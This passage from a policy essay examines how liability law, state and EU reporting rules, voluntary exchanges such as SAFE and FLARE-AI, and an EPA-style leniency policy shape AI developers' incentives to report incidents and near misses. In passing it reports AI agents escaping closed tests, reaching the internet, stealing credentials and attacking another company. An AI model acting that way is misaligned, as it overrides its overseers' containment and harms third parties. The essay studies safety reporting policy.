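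Suppose an AI developer estimates that each written near-miss report has a 1 per cent chance of becoming evidence that costs it $100 million in court. The report also has a 2 per cent chance of preventing an incident that would cost the developer $30 million and other people $100 million. For the developer, the report prevents $600,000 in expected losses but adds $1 million in expected legal costs, so the developer would prefer that nobody wrote it. For society as a whole, the report is worth $2.6 million, because it also prevents other people's losses and the court award only transfers money.

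The conflict arises in this example because the company pays more if it knew of the danger. If the law made it pay for all the harm its models caused, regardless of what it knew, a written report would not increase its liability and would help it prevent harm it would otherwise have to pay for. Legislators who want staff to report could therefore base compensation on the harm and require proof of knowledge only for the heaviest penalties. But careful developers would then also pay for accidents they could not have foreseen.

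Managers can discourage reports without breaking any whistleblower law. They might ask staff to phone instead of writing, to call an escape an "unexpected test result", or to send every concern to the legal department. Staff who don't lose a job or a bonus would have no retaliation claim. The engineer in variant A, who reports a first slip, might be sincerely thanked and quietly asked not to put it in writing next time.

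Lawyers often take part in incident investigations. OpenAI's response to the July attack involved outside counsel and experts hired to assist them, including the security company CrowdStrike. American law often lets a company withhold work done for its lawyers from the other side in a lawsuit. OpenAI still published a long account of the attack, so a company can involve lawyers and still share what it learned. But when lawyers control an investigation, other engineers can learn only from what the lawyers agree to release.

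A company in legal trouble may also want to show a judge that it has acted. Dismissing whoever left the network open is an easy and visible way to do so, even if that person reported the mistake. The error may be blameless in Reason's terms, but the company can still benefit from blaming one employee instead of its own systems.

### What companies must report

KQED reports that California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's emergency services office, but they don't have to tell the public. The duty mainly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, so OpenAI did not have to report the July attack. KQED also says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that exclusion is in a clause on models that deceive their developers. The absence of death or injury is therefore the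 stronger reason that OpenAI did not have to report.

New York's RAISE Act has a similar definition but a shorter deadline. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and its code of practice sets deadlines for companies that sign it.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
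| What a developer must report | Deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm, and some cases where a model deceives its developer | Much the same | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
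| Do near misses count? | Only certain kinds of deception that raise catastrophic risk | Only certain kinds of deception that raise catastrophic risk | Not for incident reports |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Effect of repetition | No higher maximum | Maximum rises to $3 million | No fixed increase |

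None of these laws would require a report of the engineer's near miss, because somebody corrected the setting before the model sent anything out. The European code would probably cover the attack on Hugging Face, since it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. But the AI Act regulates models that companies put on the European market, and an internal research model carried out most of the July attack. A released OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, which strengthens the argument that the code applied.

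New York's higher maximum depends on earlier violations of the Act, not on how many incidents a developer has had. Reporting an incident on time is not a violation. Like the FAA's five-year condition, the rule therefore does not count honest reports as earlier violations. But the higher maximum also does nothing about a developer that keeps having dangerous incidents and reports each one promptly, unless the developer breaks some other duty.

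Another weakness of deadlines that start at discovery is that a developer who never searches its records might never have to report anything. Anthropic's earliest incident was in April, but the company did not find it until late July, so a deadline of 72 hours or 15 days would have started only then. Legislators could close this gap by requiring regular searches and letting auditors check that companies carry them out.

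SB 53 also gives developers a reason to keep quiet about some near misses, the incidents from which others could learn with the least harm. For example, if a model has internet access for an hour during a test, that may breach the developer's published safety framework. The developer would not have to report this as a critical safety incident, and if it did so voluntarily, it would give the state evidence for a fine of up to $1 million.

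### Two voluntary channels

In August 2026 a group of companies proposed a confidential scheme for sharing reports of such events, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which is unrelated to the hospital reporting method of the same name. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat among the draft's contributors. The exchange would collect incidents and near misses, warn affected organisations, look for safeguards that fail repeatedly and publish guidance. Its founders cite NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model and want an independent body to run the exchange so that no single company controls the findings.

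SAFE could detect failures that repeat across companies, which no single company can see. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents both reached the internet from tests that should have been closed, though for different reasons. If five more companies reported the same failure, the exchange could treat it as a weakness in how the industry builds tests and recommend a common remedy.

But SAFE offers companies no formal safe harbour, a rule that spares them a penalty if they meet stated conditions. It focuses on learning rather than blame and leaves existing legal obligations in place. A private body can't promise leniency on behalf of a state, and it couldn't stop a court from ordering it to hand over a report unless another law protected the report. NASA can offer pilots more because the FAA has bound itself not to use their reports.

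The draft's plan to warn affected organisations could also deter developers from reporting. Someone has to tell a company when an AI agent has stolen its passwords, and the warning may give that company grounds to sue the developer. SAFE could leave the developer's name out of a warning about a general weakness, but the victim of a particular break-in will usually need to know who did it and what they took. Confidentiality therefore suits near misses better than completed attacks.

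In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) describe FLARE-AI, a reporting channel for outsiders. Anyone can use it to report a flaw or incident in a general-purpose AI system by filling in as few as six fields. FLARE-AI then prepares one report for all the developers, security bodies and incident databases that may need it. They built it because a researcher who finds a flaw shared by a dozen companies may otherwise spend a day or more filling in separate forms. It was still a demonstration when they released it in July, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports.

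FLARE-AI could give developers more reason to report their own mistakes, though it does not help them do so. If the victims of an attack can easily alert several organisations at once, the developer of the AI responsible is less likely to succeed in keeping the attack secret and has more to gain by reporting it first. The system cannot help if the victims have not noticed the attack, as with two of the organisations in Anthropic's case.

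### A leniency policy for companies that report themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, which Stafford modelled, has offered companies this kind of safe harbour since the 1990s. It sets deadlines and requires companies to hand over their gains, and several of its other conditions are directly relevant to AI developers.

- A company that finds a violation through regular audits or a compliance system can escape the whole punitive part of the fine. One that finds it by chance gets a 75 per cent reduction.
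- The company has to come forward before the agency, a private litigant or a whistleblower exposes the violation.
- Its 21 days to disclose begin when any employee has good reason to think a violation may have occurred.
- The policy does not cover violations that caused serious harm or may have posed an imminent and substantial danger.
- A violation that the agency has already treated leniently still counts towards the three-year bar on closely related violations at the same site.

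Under similar terms, OpenAI would probably have received no leniency for the July incident. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, and if the May warnings concerned the same problem, a 21-day limit would have expired in mid-June. Anthropic would have a much better claim, because it found its incidents through a systematic search, published them six days later and told organisations that had noticed nothing. It might still fail the condition on harm, since one model obtained credentials and reached several hundred rows of a real company's data.

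Starting the deadline when any employee learns of a problem gives the company a strong reason to hear bad news quickly. If an engineer hides a wrong setting for a month out of fear, the company loses its chance of leniency. The condition on whistleblowers creates a similar incentive, but it could also encourage a bad employer to stop its staff from going to the authorities first. A safe harbour therefore needs strong protection against retaliation.

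A safe harbour for AI developers would need a different exclusion for danger. An event that "may have posed" an imminent danger could include a near miss, such as a model almost breaking into a hospital's computers. Other developers would urgently need to know about that, but the company would get no leniency for telling them. The safe harbour could exclude serious actual harm and still cover serious near misses.

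The rule on repetition is harder to adapt, because its effect depends on how broadly regulators define a related violation. If every escape from a test counts as the same kind of violation, a large developer might use up its leniency with one report and have little reason to make another. But if every software flaw counts separately, no developer will ever be a repeat offender. A better test is whether the company carried out the repair it promised after the previous report. A developer should keep its leniency if its agents escape through a newly discovered flaw despite a thorough repair, but lose it if it promised automatic shutdown and failed to install it, even if it reports promptly.

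The policy protects companies better than it protects their staff. The agency may recommend that prosecutors charge individual managers or employees even when it spares the company. An AI developer with the same protection could use an engineer's honest report to earn leniency, then fire the engineer to show that it had dealt with the problem. Legislators could prevent this by refusing leniency to any company that uses a self-report to punish an honest mistake. The company could still discipline staff for recklessness that it proves with other evidence.

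### Whether AI developers should get a safe harbour

The main argument for a safe harbour is that regulators cannot easily find these events themselves. The victims of Anthropic's intrusions had not noticed them, and the laws do not cover most near misses. A safe harbour could also fix the mismatch in SB 53 by waiving the fine when a developer promptly reports and corrects a harmless breach of its own framework.

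Opponents can point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed incidents without a promise of leniency, so a safe harbour would partly reward companies for what they were already doing. But the companies made those disclosures before California sued, and they may be more cautious now. The alleged gap between 27 public incidents and more than 80 also suggests that a company that discloses some incidents may still leave out many others. Research on the environmental policy raises a similar concern, because the violations companies disclosed were minor compared with those inspectors found.

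These objections are weaker against a narrow safe harbour. It could cover near misses, and incidents that a company finds before anyone else does, provided the company gives investigators its full records and completes the repair. It could still let victims claim compensation and judges order safer tests. A company that confesses after its victim has published the evidence would get little or no protection, although a regulator could still give it some credit for cooperating.

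Congress could also remove the duties that such a safe harbour would modify. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Great American AI Act has passed, but either could suspend the reporting duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, along with New York's higher fines for repeated violations. The effect would depend largely on what federal duties replaced them.

California's suit might survive because Bonta brought it under general laws on business practices and public nuisance, though OpenAI could argue that a federal law blocked it. If Congress ended the state reporting duties without replacing them but left the general laws in force, AI law would no longer require developers to report even deaths to those states. Developers could still be sued over anything they chose to disclose.
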